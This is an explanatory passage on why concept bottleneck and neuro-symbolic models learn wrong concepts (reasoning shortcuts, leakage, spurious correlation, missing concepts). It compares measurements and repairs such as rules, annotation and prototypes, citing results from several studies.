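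Concept annotations improved the concepts and the rules and reduced collapse. The other remedies improved neither the concepts nor the rules, even when the researchers combined the three annotation-free methods. Contrastive learning did reduce collapse, but a model can use all ten values and still mix up the digits. The preprint reports similar results for the probabilistic variant of Deep Symbolic Learning.

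Reconstruction failed even though it should have worked in theory. Every joint shortcut in this version of the task merges digits, and a perfect decoder would rule out merging. But the decoder in these experiments also received extra variables meant to capture handwriting style. If those variables carry a digit's identity, the decoder can redraw the digit even when the concepts have merged it with others. The theoretical guarantee assumes that style and concepts stay separate.

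Bortolotti and colleagues also mention a more encouraging result from the same year. Goyal and colleagues proved that a variant of the bottleneck model can recover the intended concepts from labels if its training includes a penalty that favours sparse solutions. However, Bortolotti and colleagues expect that a sparsity penalty on the linear layer of their own bottleneck model would increase collapse on the driving photographs, though they have not tested this.

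## Which explanation fits which failure?

A concept bottleneck model for birds usually trains on 112 annotated concepts per photograph. These annotations leave little of the ambiguity that allows reasoning shortcuts, so if the model's "wing colour" represents something else, there must be another cause. Researchers have proposed several, and each needs a different test.

| Explanation | How the failure arises | What it predicts | Test |
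|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous task (reasoning shortcut) | Several groundings give the right labels | Concepts are wrong even after rounding to yes or no | Add annotations or missing combinations and see whether the grounding changes |
| Leakage | A concept's score carries more than the concept's value | Rounded concepts are right, but rounding costs label accuracy | Replace each score with the model's own rounded answer |
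| Spurious correlation | The extractor detects something that accompanies the concept in training | Concepts score well until their companion is missing | Cover the part of the image that shows the concept |
| Incomplete or noisy concepts | The listed concepts don't determine the label, or the annotations are wrong | Even the annotated concepts give poor labels | Train a classifier on the annotations alone |
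| Poor read-out | The network represents the concept, but the analyst's probe misses it | A better probe finds it | Check the probe on a representation that is known to hold the information |

Most papers report label accuracy and concept accuracy, but these two scores can't distinguish between the explanations. Accurate labels with inaccurate concepts fit both an ambiguous task and a poor read-out. If both scores are high, the concepts may be sound, but leakage or spurious correlation can produce the same result. The explanations can also combine, because leakage can improve label accuracy when the listed concepts don't determine the label.

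### Measuring leakage

Koh and colleagues described three ways to train a bottleneck model, and the choice affects how easily the model leaks. In *independent* training, the inference layer learns from the annotated concepts, which are 0 or 1. In *sequential* training, it learns from the scores of an already trained concept extractor. In *joint* training, the extractor and the inference layer learn together, and a weight λ sets how much concept errors count relative to label errors. Scores of 0.4 and 0.1 both mean "absent", but an inference layer that learns from scores can treat them differently.

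Two measures of this extra information come from Parisini and colleagues. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, write them as follows, where c is a true concept, ĉ the model's score for it and y the label:

concept-task leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

inter-concept leakage = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)] / √(H(ĉᵢ) · H(ĉⱼ)))

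H is entropy, the uncertainty about a quantity in bits. I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. Both measures are therefore *excess* mutual information, which is the mutual information between the scores and the label, or between the scores themselves, minus the same quantity for the true concepts.

Suppose that pedestrians and red lights each appear in half of all street scenes, independently, and that a car must stop for either. It stops in three quarters of the scenes, so the uncertainty about the label is 0.81 bits. Knowing whether there is a pedestrian removes 0.31 bits. Now suppose the model's pedestrian score is 0.9 if there is a pedestrian, 0.4 if there is only a red light, and 0.1 if there is neither. Rounded to 0 or 1, the score is always right. But the unrounded score also reveals the label, since the car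 can go only when the score is 0.1, so it removes all 0.81 bits. The concept-task leakage is (0.81 − 0.31) / 0.81 = 0.62.

The true concepts in this example share no information. If the red-light score is 0 or 1, the pedestrian score shares 0.5 bits with it, and the inter-concept leakage is 0.5 / √(1.5 × 1) = 0.41.

These measures don't reliably detect reasoning shortcuts, and a high score doesn't show which kind of failure caused it. If the model swaps pedestrians and red lights, each concept reveals as much about the label as before, and both measures are zero even though the grounding is wrong. If "red light" fires for both red lights and pedestrians, its concept-task leakage is 0.62, the same as for the leaky pedestrian score that still rounds to the correct value.

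High leakage can also accompany simple errors in detecting concepts. Moreau and colleagues trained a bottleneck model to classify news articles from their text and pictures, and found significantly more concept-task leakage in poorly detected concepts than in well-detected ones. Concepts that leaked more about the label also tended to share more information with each other.

### Why the lowest leakage score is no proof

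Skirzyński and colleagues computed both measures for four kinds of bottleneck model: the standard model, one that represents each concept by a vector instead of a number (a *concept embedding model*), one that represents each concept by a probability distribution, and an energy-based model, which scores how well image, concepts and label fit together. The models had to sort pictures of fictional robots into two types, which the researchers had defined by a rule about the robots' body parts.

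| Model | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embeddings | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The figures come from one training run per model, so the small gap between the embedding model and the probabilistic one may be chance. The energy-based model's score is far below the others, but its concepts may still be unsound. Until a person intervenes, this model predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts, so its concept scores don't need to carry extra information about the label.

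The model's label predictions are only loosely connected to its concepts. Correcting one concept per robot changed its accuracy from 74.0% to 72.5%. When Skirzyński and colleagues retrained it without the concept terms in its loss, over four training runs, it became about 8 percentage points more accurate. Learning the concepts had made its encoding of the image less useful for predicting the label.

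A model's concepts can also be irrelevant even when every prediction passes through them. Many recent bottleneck models use one linear layer to compute concept scores from a pretrained network's features, and another to compute the label from those scores. Two linear layers in a row amount to a single one, so the model can behave like an ordinary linear classifier whatever its concepts are called. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) showed this on ImageNet100, an image classification task, where such models reached more than 85% accuracy with random strings of letters or terms from Roman law as concepts.

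### Replacing scores with the model's own answers

Skirzyński and colleagues tested for leakage more directly. They intervened with the model's own answers, rounding each extractor output to "present" or "absent" and replacing it with the standard value for that answer. This keeps every answer the same but erases anything else the output carried, so any loss of accuracy must come from the erased information.

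The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots where they intervened:

| Model and source of concepts | Own answers | True values |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, the labelling rule's own concepts | 0.0 | +25.4 |
| Concept embeddings, the labelling rule's own concepts | −16.4 | +18.0 |
| Bottleneck model, concepts annotated by CLIP | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| Bottleneck model, concepts written by a language model | −7.8 | −7.8 |

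The standard model loses nothing, probably because its inference layer learned from annotated concepts, so it could not learn to use the scores. Scores can therefore contain extra information that the label doesn't depend on. The embedding model depends heavily on this extra information, though true values still help it overall. In the last two rows, correcting the concepts makes the predictions worse, and rounding alone accounts for most or all of the loss.

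### Leakage with perfect concept accuracy

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective. The objective rewards the pedestrian score for predicting whether a pedestrian is present but doesn't penalise it for encoding other information. In the worst case, the score could encode the whole image and still satisfy the objective.

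One test left some known properties of the images off the concept list. One network then predicted an omitted property from the true concepts, and another predicted it from the true concepts plus the model's scores. The difference between the two networks' performance shows how much information the scores carry about a property they were not meant to represent.

Every model got 100% of the concepts right on MPI3D and Shapes3D, two collections of images of simple objects. Yet the standard bottleneck model's scores reduced uncertainty about the hidden properties related to the task by 28% on MPI3D and 18% on Shapes3D. They also reduced uncertainty about properties unrelated to the task by 7% and 21%, though the model had no reason to keep information about them.

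Almudévar and colleagues then penalized any information in a score beyond its concept. At the strongest setting, the scores contained no information about the hidden properties, and label accuracy fell from about 100% to 25% on MPI3D and 30% on Shapes3D. Nearly all the standard model's success on these tasks had therefore depended on leakage.

The effect was much smaller on bird photographs. The scores for these images removed only 3.8% of the uncertainty about hidden attributes, the same as in an unrestricted network, and the strongest penalty reduced label accuracy from 77.6% to 73.5%. The two collections of simple objects are an extreme case because their listed concepts provide so little information about the label.

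### Where does the accuracy on birds come from?

In October 2026, Saralajew and colleagues published the most detailed attempt to separate the explanations. They first tested how accurately the 200 species could be identified from the concepts alone. Classifiers given only the original annotations for each photograph reached at most 37.5% accuracy, while the accuracy reported for bottleneck models is usually above 70%. The 37.5% is not a strict ceiling, because the annotations contain errors and a network can detect differences of degree that yes-or-no labels omit. But the gap is too large to credit the models' accuracy to the concepts without further checks.

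The extra accuracy could come from information that bypasses the concept scores or is hidden inside them. To find out which, the researchers trained a linear classifier, called a *probe*, to predict the species from the finished model's concept scores alone.

| Model and annotations | Model's own accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, species-wide | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
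| Concept embeddings, species-wide | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Standard, per photograph | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Concept embeddings, per photograph | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

The concept embedding model relies partly on information that users can't see in its scores. The gap between the model's accuracy and the probe's is 7 points with species-wide annotations and 15 points with annotations for each photograph.

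A weak probe would produce the same gap, so that explanation has to be ruled out. When the researchers ran the same kind of probe on the model's internal vectors, it reached 75.0% and 68.6%, close to the model's own accuracy. The probe can therefore find the information where it exists. The researchers had no equivalent check for the standard model, so its smaller gaps are harder to interpret.

With species-wide annotations, rounding the scores lowered accuracy by less than one point, so leakage through fine differences between scores can't explain much of the accuracy. The yes-or-no pattern alone identifies the species, which points towards spurious correlation. The model may recognise the bird as a whole and then output the concepts typical of that species.

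### Looking through a small window

Saralajew and colleagues tested this by limiting how much of the photograph each concept detector could use. They used networks that compute each score from a single square patch, and measured what a probe could recover from the scores.

| Width of patch | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network, no such limit | 95.8% | 72.1% |
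| 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Most of the species information in the standard network's scores seems to come from outside any small patch. Scores from a network limited to 33-pixel patches contain about as much species information as the annotations do. But a small window also makes shapes and patterns hard to see, and replacing a network changes more than its field of view, so the researchers present the figures as evidence about the mechanism, not an exact breakdown of the accuracy.

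Separately, joint training can make concept scores match the concepts less closely. When the 33-pixel model also learned to predict the species, concept accuracy fell from 90% to 71%, while the probe's accuracy rose from 43% to 55%.

A small window doesn't guarantee that the detector responds to the right part of the image. With species-wide annotations, the strongest response for head concepts was close to the head 80% of the time, but the strongest response for body concepts was close to the body only 18% of the time. The detectors mostly predicted body, wing and tail concepts from the head, which is the most distinctive part of many birds. Training on annotations for each photograph changed the figures to 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

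The researchers also blurred the body part that a concept refers to. In the concept embedding model, this lowered the concept's score, which runs from 0 to 1, by only 0.034 on average. Blurring a random area lowered it by about half as much. Yet blurring the body part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, and a user watching the concept scores could not have told from them why.

### Swapping concept detectors between models

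In June 2026, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez published results that look more reassuring. They trained five bottleneck models on the bird photographs from different starting points, then combined each model's concept detector with the classification layers of the other four. The original models identified 70.7% of the birds and the mixed pairs 70.2%, a difference of 0.49 points averaged over 20 combinations.

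However, their classification layers reached 99.5% when given the annotated concepts. Saralajew and colleagues reached only 37.5% with annotations for each photograph, so the swap test must have used the species-wide annotations, which almost identify the species. Swapping reveals a code that a detector shares only with its own classification layer, but not mistakes that all the models share. For example, five detectors that all infer wing colour from the bird's head would pass the test.

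The test was more revealing on computer-generated shapes, where a model had to sort pictures into five classes using ten concepts such as "red" and "circle". Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez varied λ, the weight on concept errors in joint training:

| λ | Matched pairs | Swapped pairs | Agreement with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

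At λ = 0.01, the models still classified almost every picture correctly, but accuracy on swapped pairs was no better than guessing among five classes, and the concepts matched the truth only about half the time. The researchers call this leakage. A joint reasoning shortcut explains it at least as well, because weak concept supervision lets the model learn its own code for the concepts and rules that fit that code.

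They add that each training run learns its own permutation of the concepts, which would explain why a few mixed pairs worked by chance while most failed. Permutation alone would do little damage, since a person can rename the concepts. But the swap test can't distinguish permuted concepts from merged ones. To do that, an analyst has to match the learned concepts to the true ones before comparing them, as Bortolotti and colleagues did for the models that learned their own rules.

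### A missing concept

The robot task also shows how a concept list can be incomplete. The test pictures include ten kinds of feet, five flat and five pointy, and the label depends on whether the feet are pointy. The training pictures include only six of these kinds. Annotators working from the training pictures would list those six as separate concepts and have no concept for the other four.

Robots whose feet aren't covered by the concept list make up 40% of the test set. When Skirzyński and colleagues corrected every listed concept, the standard bottleneck model was right on 77% of these robots and 92% of the rest, because corrections can't supply a missing concept. When the list included "pointy feet", the figures were 91% and 93%.

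Leaky models did not make up for the gap in this experiment, although in principle they could, since information from the image reaches their predictions outside the listed concepts. The concept embedding model had stored the shape of the unlisted feet, and a probe trained on robots with such feet recovered it with 99% accuracy. But probes trained on the familiar feet recovered it with only 30% to 90% accuracy, depending on the training run. The model's own prediction layer had also seen only familiar feet and made little use of the stored shape, so in this case the poor read-out was inside the model.

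### The case for leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that gaps like this are normal outside the laboratory because nobody can list and annotate every concept a task might need. A model that uses only the listed concepts will then be inaccurate, and people won't use it. On this view, a designer should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it.

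The paper calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. For a model with some extra, unnamed neurons Z beside its concept scores, they are:

- sufficiency: I(Y; Z | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)
- localisation: I(Y; Ĉᵢ | Z, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

Sufficiency means that the extra neurons hold any information the image contains about the label beyond the true concepts. Localisation means that each concept's information is in its own score, where a person can change it. The subscript −i stands for all the concepts except the i-th. To encourage both properties, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training term that measures the label error after setting all the concepts to their true values.

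The main test used only 22 of the bird concepts. It compared a model that used these concepts alone with one that also had 500 unnamed neurons and was trained with the extra term.

| | With 500 unnamed neurons | Concepts only |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Concept quality (ROC-AUC) | 93.7% | 93.9% |

ROC-AUC is the chance that the model scores a random example with the concept higher than one without it. The leaky model also did better when people corrected its concepts. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest final-layer weights in the leaky and concept-only models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same. Two concept-only models with different starting points shared 4.5, while a leaky model trained without the extra term shared only 2.0 with the concept-only model.

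The paper's best argument is that the concept-only model doesn't explain the label any better. If the list of concepts is incomplete, neither model can fully explain the label through its concepts, and the concept-only model is wrong far more often.

But comparing the weights doesn't show how much the named concepts contribute in total. The 26 additional points of accuracy must come mainly from the unnamed neurons, which can together decide many predictions even if each has a small weight. A user who reads the five largest weights would get a similar explanation from both models, although one also uses 500 signals that the explanation doesn't mention. Espinosa Zarlenga also sets aside the concern that leakage encourages spurious shortcuts, treating it as a problem of neural networks in general.

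### Can a correct correction do harm?

In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (October 2026), Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, examine whether benign leakage is safe for interventions. They define *intervention harm* as an increase in the average label error after a person sets some concepts to their true values. They prove that this harm can be arbitrarily large no matter how close sufficiency is to holding exactly, even if localisation does hold exactly.

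Suppose, for example, that a car must stop only for pedestrians. Its pedestrian detector sometimes errs, equally often with and without a pedestrian, and an unnamed neuron is on exactly when it errs. The inference layer has learned to reverse the concept whenever that neuron is on, so every label is right. If a person corrects the detector's "no pedestrian" to "pedestrian", the neuron stays on, the layer reverses the corrected value, and the car fails to stop. Both conditions for benign leakage hold. The pedestrian concept determines the label, so the neuron adds no information about it, and given the neuron, the concept's score determines the label.

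Espinosa Zarlenga's training term would penalise this layer, because it trains the model on corrected concepts. But the term covers only the case where *all* the concepts are corrected. A radiologist or driver with dozens of concepts to check will correct only a few, and Verghese and colleagues' strongest point is that these partial interventions are the normal use of such a model.

They tested this on the bird photographs with 80 different lists of 50 concepts. For each list they trained three models with extra unnamed neurons and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders.

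| Training | Change in error after all corrections | Average of the worst increase along the way | Orders in which the error was at some point above its starting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Espinosa Zarlenga's term | −0.0019 | 0.0054 | 91.2% |
| With an added penalty on harmful steps | – | 0.0004 | 51.4% |

Without either term, correcting all the concepts raised the average error by 0.0198. Espinosa Zarlenga's term removed that increase, but in 91.2% of the correction orders the model still did worse at some point than with no corrections. The added penalty applies whenever correcting one more concept increases the error, and it almost eliminated the large increases. Species accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout.

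The 91.2% sounds worse than it is, because an order counts as harmful if the average error ever rises above its value before the first correction, however slightly, and the typical worst increase was small. But a small average increase over many photographs can include serious harm in a few cases. Harm was also greater for lists of concepts that explained less about the species, the same lists where leakage is supposed to be necessary.

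### What would perfect annotation fix?

If every training example were labeled with the correct value of every listed concept, two of the causes would disappear: noisy annotations, and reasoning shortcuts in the concepts, since the training data would no longer leave the concepts ambiguous. A model that learns its own rules could still get them wrong for combinations it had never seen, as the bottleneck model did on the missing even-odd pairs.

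Correct annotations would reduce spurious correlation but not eliminate it, because they show whether a concept is present, not which part of the picture shows it. In an example from Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, wings always appear against a blue background, so a detector can learn the background instead. In the bird audit, replacing species-wide annotations with annotations for each photograph greatly reduced the detectors' reliance on the head. Even so, the detectors responded near the tail for only 8% of tail concepts and near the leg for only 4% of leg concepts, though errors in the new annotations may partly explain this.

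Leakage would remain even if every concept were predicted correctly, because the annotations do not penalise a score for carrying extra information. The bottleneck models on MPI3D and Shapes3D predicted every concept correctly, but their scores still revealed properties that were not on the list of concepts.

Annotating the training data doesn't improve the probe, so a poor read-out would remain a problem wherever an analyst has to search for concepts inside a trained network. Models with an explicit concept layer avoid this search, but the concept embedding model shows that such a layer can also fail to use information the model has stored.

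Incomplete concept lists would also remain a problem, since perfect values for the listed concepts can't supply a missing one. Even with every listed concept corrected, the robot classifier was wrong about almost a quarter of the robots whose feet were not on its list.

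## Can better training or more annotation repair the concepts?

Annotating every concept in every training example would remove the ambiguity behind reasoning shortcuts, but developers choose neuro-symbolic models partly to avoid that work. Repairs that take less work change the rules, the labels, the training loss or the network so that fewer wrong groundings fit the data. Most remove one kind of shortcut and leave another, and on small tasks we can work out by hand which shortcuts each repair removes.

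### Adding rules

A developer can add a true rule that excludes some combinations of concepts. One rule in BDD-OIA, for example, is that a red light and a green light cannot occur together. In the car task with three concepts, this rule excludes two of the eight concept vectors, and the number of mappings that fit every label falls from 186,624 to 4⁴ × 2² = 1,024. The model can still report a lone pedestrian as a lone red light, because the new rule does not involve pedestrians.

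Adding rules requires no annotation, but the rules must hold without exception, and some tasks have none left to add. A model can also satisfy a new rule in an unintended way. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, removed every label for the digit 6 from a set of handwritten digits and instead supplied the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. A model can obey this rule by never reporting a 9 for a turned image. DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and two other systems avoided the answer 9 for 94% to 100% of the turned images and recognised no 6s.

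Takemura and Inoue's method writes the rules as a matrix of zeros and ones, with a row for each rule and columns for basic statements, such as "the first image is a 2 and the second is a 3", and their negations. Matrix multiplication then gives how far the network's current answers break each rule, and training corrects the statements responsible. When the missing digit was 6, this model recognised 92.3% of the 6s, while an older system, DeepStochLog, recognised 97.7%. When the missing digit was 9, DeepStochLog recognised 96.2% and the matrix method 65.6%. The matrix method helps against empty compliance with a rule, but so does DeepStochLog.

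### Asking for more than one label

In *multi-task learning*, the model predicts several labels from the same concepts. The digit example with two training pairs (4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5) shows how much the choice of the second label matters. When the model predicts only the sum, 60 mappings fit both pairs.

| Labels for each pair | Ways to read 4 and 5 | Ways to read 3 and 2 | Mappings that fit |
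|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| Sum, and whether the first digit is larger | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Sum and product | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Sum, product, and whether the first digit is larger | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum and difference | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The comparison removes the shortcut that reads 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 1, 3 and 6, because 3 is larger than 2 but 1 is not larger than 4. It leaves 14 others, such as the one that reads 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 1, 4, 3 and 6.

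Adding the product leaves four mappings, although Marconato and colleagues state in their overview that it leaves only the intended one. Swapping the two digits in a pair changes neither the sum nor the product, so the network can read 4 as 5 and 5 as 4, or 3 as 2 and 2 as 3, or do both. Only a label that depends on the order of the digits can rule out these swaps, and their difference rules out all of them.

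In the driving task, also training the model to answer "may an ambulance cross in an emergency?" would separate pedestrians from red lights, since only a pedestrian makes the answer no. Someone would have to label every scene with the answer, though, which would amount to annotating the pedestrians. Marconato and colleagues add that it may not be obvious which natural task would remove all the remaining shortcuts.

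### Adding new combinations

Collecting examples of new combinations is another way to add constraints. Takemura and Inoue tested this on a task with the digits 0 to 4, starting with four sums and then including as many as three others. The table shows the share of these digits that two systems read correctly. NeurASP is a 2020 system that combines a neural network with a logic solver.

| Sums in the training data | Mappings that fit | Matrix method | NeurASP |
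|---|---|---|---|
| 0+0, 0+1, 2+3, 2+4 | 3 | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| The same and 0+2 | 1 | 68.3% | 97.4% |
| The same, 0+2 and 0+3 | 1 | 80.1% | 91.7% |
| The same, 0+2 and 0+4 | 1 | 81.8% | 99.4% |
| The same, 0+2, 0+3 and 0+4 | 1 | 99.5% | 99.3% |

With four sums, the two wrong mappings label 0 and 1 correctly and mislabel every 2, 3 and 4. Since 0s and 1s make up about 41% of the test images, the first row is what we would expect from models that had learned a shortcut.

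The sum 0 + 2 = 2 determines the meaning of 2, and therefore of 3 and 4. From the second row on, the labels allow only the intended reading, so the remaining errors are failures of training. NeurASP then reached 97.4%, while the matrix method needed two more sums to catch up, so most of the repair came from the added sums.

DeepProbLog scored 0.2% in all five settings. A model that fitted "0 + 0 = 0" would have read the 0s correctly and scored at least 19%. DeepProbLog had therefore not learned this task at all, and its score is not evidence about shortcuts. All of these experiments used handwritten digits.

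### Extra terms in the training loss

Four other repairs need no new labels. They add a term to the loss that penalises some of the wrong mappings. The standard test for them is the 16-pair version of digit addition, where the reading of the 4 determines the other even digits and the reading of the 9 determines the other odd ones. Each can go six ways, so 36 mappings fit the sums if one network reads each digit separately. (This makes 35 shortcuts, although Andolfi and Giunchiglia put the number at 49.)

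*Reconstruction* adds a decoder that redraws the images from the concepts, which penalises the model for giving two digits the same value. Only two of the 36 mappings give the ten digits ten different values. One is the intended mapping, and the other swaps odd and even digits, for example reading 4 as 9 and 9 as 4. A model that misreads every digit could therefore still reconstruct the images perfectly. The decoder also makes the model larger and harder to train, and redrawing a street scene from 21 yes-or-no concepts is impractical without extra information such as the outlines of the objects.

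*Contrastive learning* trains the network to give altered copies of an image the same concepts and different images different ones. It also discourages merging and needs no decoder. However, it has no formal guarantee, and it cannot distinguish the intended reading from the odd-even exchange either. The alterations have to preserve the concept, which is not always easy, because rotating one digit can produce another.

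*Entropy maximisation* rewards the model for spreading its predictions evenly over the concept values in a batch of examples. It takes little effort to add and discourages the model from merging concepts, but a model that swaps two equally common concepts earns the same reward as one that predicts them correctly. On driving data, it also pushes the model towards false concept frequencies. Andolfi and Giunchiglia count 116 frames with pedestrians marked as an obstacle among the 16,080 training frames of BDD-OIA, so a model that predicted pedestrians in half the frames would nearly always be wrong when it did so.

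*Smoothing* penalises very confident concept predictions. It rules out a model that is certain every pedestrian is a red light, but it allows one that always splits its probability evenly between "pedestrian only" and "red light only". Under DeepProbLog's objective, that second model still gives "stop" a probability of 1. Smoothing also works against annotation and reconstruction, which both push the concepts towards certainty.

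Andolfi and Giunchiglia compared two of these terms with annotation on the 16-pair task, separately and together. The scores are concept F1.

| Repair | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Reconstruction | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Entropy | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Annotating every 4 and 9 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Reconstruction and entropy | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.61 |
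| Reconstruction and annotation | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Entropy and annotation | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| All three | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Prototypes, one annotated image per digit | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Reconstruction did worse in practice than expected from the hand count. All three systems still used only three of the ten digit values. A model can make all the training labels (6, 10 and 12) from the values 3, 5 and 7 (3 + 3, 3 + 7 or 5 + 5, and 5 + 7), so the models had probably settled on a mapping like this. A decoder cannot redraw ten digits from three values alone, so either it got the digit's identity from somewhere other than the concepts, as may have happened with the handwriting-style variables in the experiments on learned rules, or the reconstruction term had too little weight to matter.

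### Annotating the concepts

Concept supervision attacks the ambiguity directly. How many annotations it takes depends on how the network reads its input.

Suppose the car's network looks at the whole scene and can learn any mapping. Annotating a scene with only a pedestrian fixes how the network reads such scenes, and reduces the number of mappings that fit from 186,624 to 6⁵ × 2² = 31,104. But it need not change how the network reads a pedestrian next to a green light. To leave only the intended mapping, a developer would have to annotate at least one example of each of the eight combinations of concepts, and every further yes-or-no concept can double the number of combinations. This is the worst case. A real network that recognises a lone pedestrian will often recognise one beside a green light too, but the labels do not guarantee it.

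A network that reads each object separately needs less annotation, because what it learns about an object applies to every combination containing that object. Two digits form 100 pairs, but a network that reads one digit at a time needs at most ten annotated images, one for each digit. The rules can reduce this number further. In the task with two training pairs, an annotated 4 determines the 5 and an annotated 3 determines the 2, so two annotated images leave only one of the 60 mappings. For the exclusive-or of two bits, a single annotated 0 removes the only shortcut. Reading digits separately also prevents the network from swapping the order of two digits, an error that doesn't change any sum.

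In the 16-pair task, annotating the 4s and 9s should therefore have been enough for a network that reads digits separately. Yet with those annotations DeepProbLog scored 0.01 and still used only three digit values. A score that low means it misread even the 4s and 9s, so ambiguity left by the annotations was not the cause. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia added the entropy term, the score rose to 0.96, probably because the term kept the model from settling on three values early in training, before the annotations had much effect. The same combination of annotations and entropy term raised the Semantic Loss's score only to 0.31. Evidently, a model can still get stuck on a wrong reading during training even when every shortcut has been ruled out in theory.

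Processing each object separately is harder in street scenes than in images of digits. A developer has to supply the outline of every object or rely on a detector that makes mistakes. Some driving concepts, such as "the road is clear" or "there is no lane on the left", also do not belong to any single object.

### One annotated image per concept

Andolfi and Giunchiglia built annotation into the network's structure, so that it affects every training step. Their network turns each image x into a list of numbers f(x), called an *embedding*. For each concept value c, the average embedding of the annotated images is its *prototype*, z_c. The closer a new image lies to a prototype, the more probable the model considers that value:

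p(c | x) = exp(−‖f(x) − z_c‖²) / Σ_c′ exp(−‖f(x) − z_c′‖²)

The sum is over all values the concept can take. A neuro-symbolic system such as DeepProbLog then applies its rules to these probabilities as usual.

Prototypes change how the network learns from images without annotations. In an ordinary network, training with the Semantic Loss can pull the prediction toward any concept value that satisfies the rules, whatever the image looks like. With prototypes, the size of each correction also depends on how close the image already is to each prototype. Andolfi and Giunchiglia give the example of a picture of a dog that the network could classify as a dog, a cat, a duck or a shark. In the ordinary network, the correction is about 1.0 for each animal. With prototypes, it is about 2.0 for the dog, 0.3 for the cat, 0.25 for the duck and almost zero for the shark.

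They also prove that one annotated image per value can remove as many shortcuts as annotating every image of that value. The proof assumes that all images of one value lie closest to the same prototype and that different values have different prototypes. This means the network already separates the concepts and can only have given them the wrong names. The assumption is reasonable for handwritten digits, but it fails for a driving model that treats pedestrians and red lights as one concept, because that model has not separated them.

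Systems other than DeepProbLog also improved on digits and patterns. With one annotated image per concept value, concept F1 reached at least 0.95 on the 16-pair task in all four systems tested, and at least 0.90 on the patterns in all three tested on them.

The researchers also tested whether the annotated images alone would have done as well, by training ordinary networks on the same images and more than 150 altered copies before the main training. On the digits, the concept scores were between 0.22 and 0.55, far below those with the prototypes. On the patterns, they were 0.90 or 0.91, almost the same as with the prototypes. A few annotated examples were therefore enough to repair the concepts for the patterns, where all squares look much alike, and the prototypes helped only with the more varied handwriting.

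The method can also place a prototype for a value that has no annotated image, near the average of the known prototypes, but DeepProbLog's score on the patterns then fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one concept value had no example and to 0.42 when two had none.

### Choosing among the valid answers

A related family of methods uses the rules to list the concept combinations that would explain a label, then trains the network towards the most plausible one. *Abductive learning*, the best-known version, does not guarantee that the chosen combination is the true one. If two digits add up to 10, there are nine valid pairs, from 1 and 9 to 9 and 1, and the network's predictions at the start of training give no good basis for choosing among them.

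Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, published in September, supply that reason with prototypes. Their method, Soft-PNet, works as follows:

1. Before training, a solver prepares a list of valid concept combinations.
2. For each training example, the method keeps the combinations that explain the label and best match the prototypes, 20 of them in the digit task.
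3. As training continues, it tries small random changes to these candidates and tends to keep the changes that match the images better.
4. The network learns to predict the surviving candidates, usually weighted by how well they match. In the digit task, it learns from the best one alone.

Unlike the earlier prototype method, Soft-PNet does not require the developer to write a differentiable version of the rules for every task. The researchers compared it with a search that has no prototypes and with their own rerun of Andolfi and Giunchiglia's prototypes combined with the Semantic Loss. The table gives the share of concepts each method got right, averaged over ten runs.

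| Task | Images annotated for the prototypes | Search without prototypes | Prototypes and Semantic Loss | Soft-PNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit sums, 16 training pairs | 10 | 27.3% | 85.4% | 96.4% |
| Sudoku, 4 × 4 | 4 | 31.8% | 98.8% | 98.6% |
| Patterns | 9 | – | 91.5% | 90.3% |

In the Sudoku task, a model only has to decide whether a board filled with handwritten digits is valid. Renaming the four digits in any of the 24 possible ways keeps every valid board valid, so a model can't learn which digit is which from validity labels alone, however many boards it sees. The search without prototypes identified 31.8% of the digits correctly, not far above the 25% expected from a random renaming, but four annotated images solved the problem.

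The digit result is the most informative because the test paired odd digits with even ones, which never happened in training. Soft-PNet got 93.0% of these new sums right, while the search without prototypes got 5.1%.

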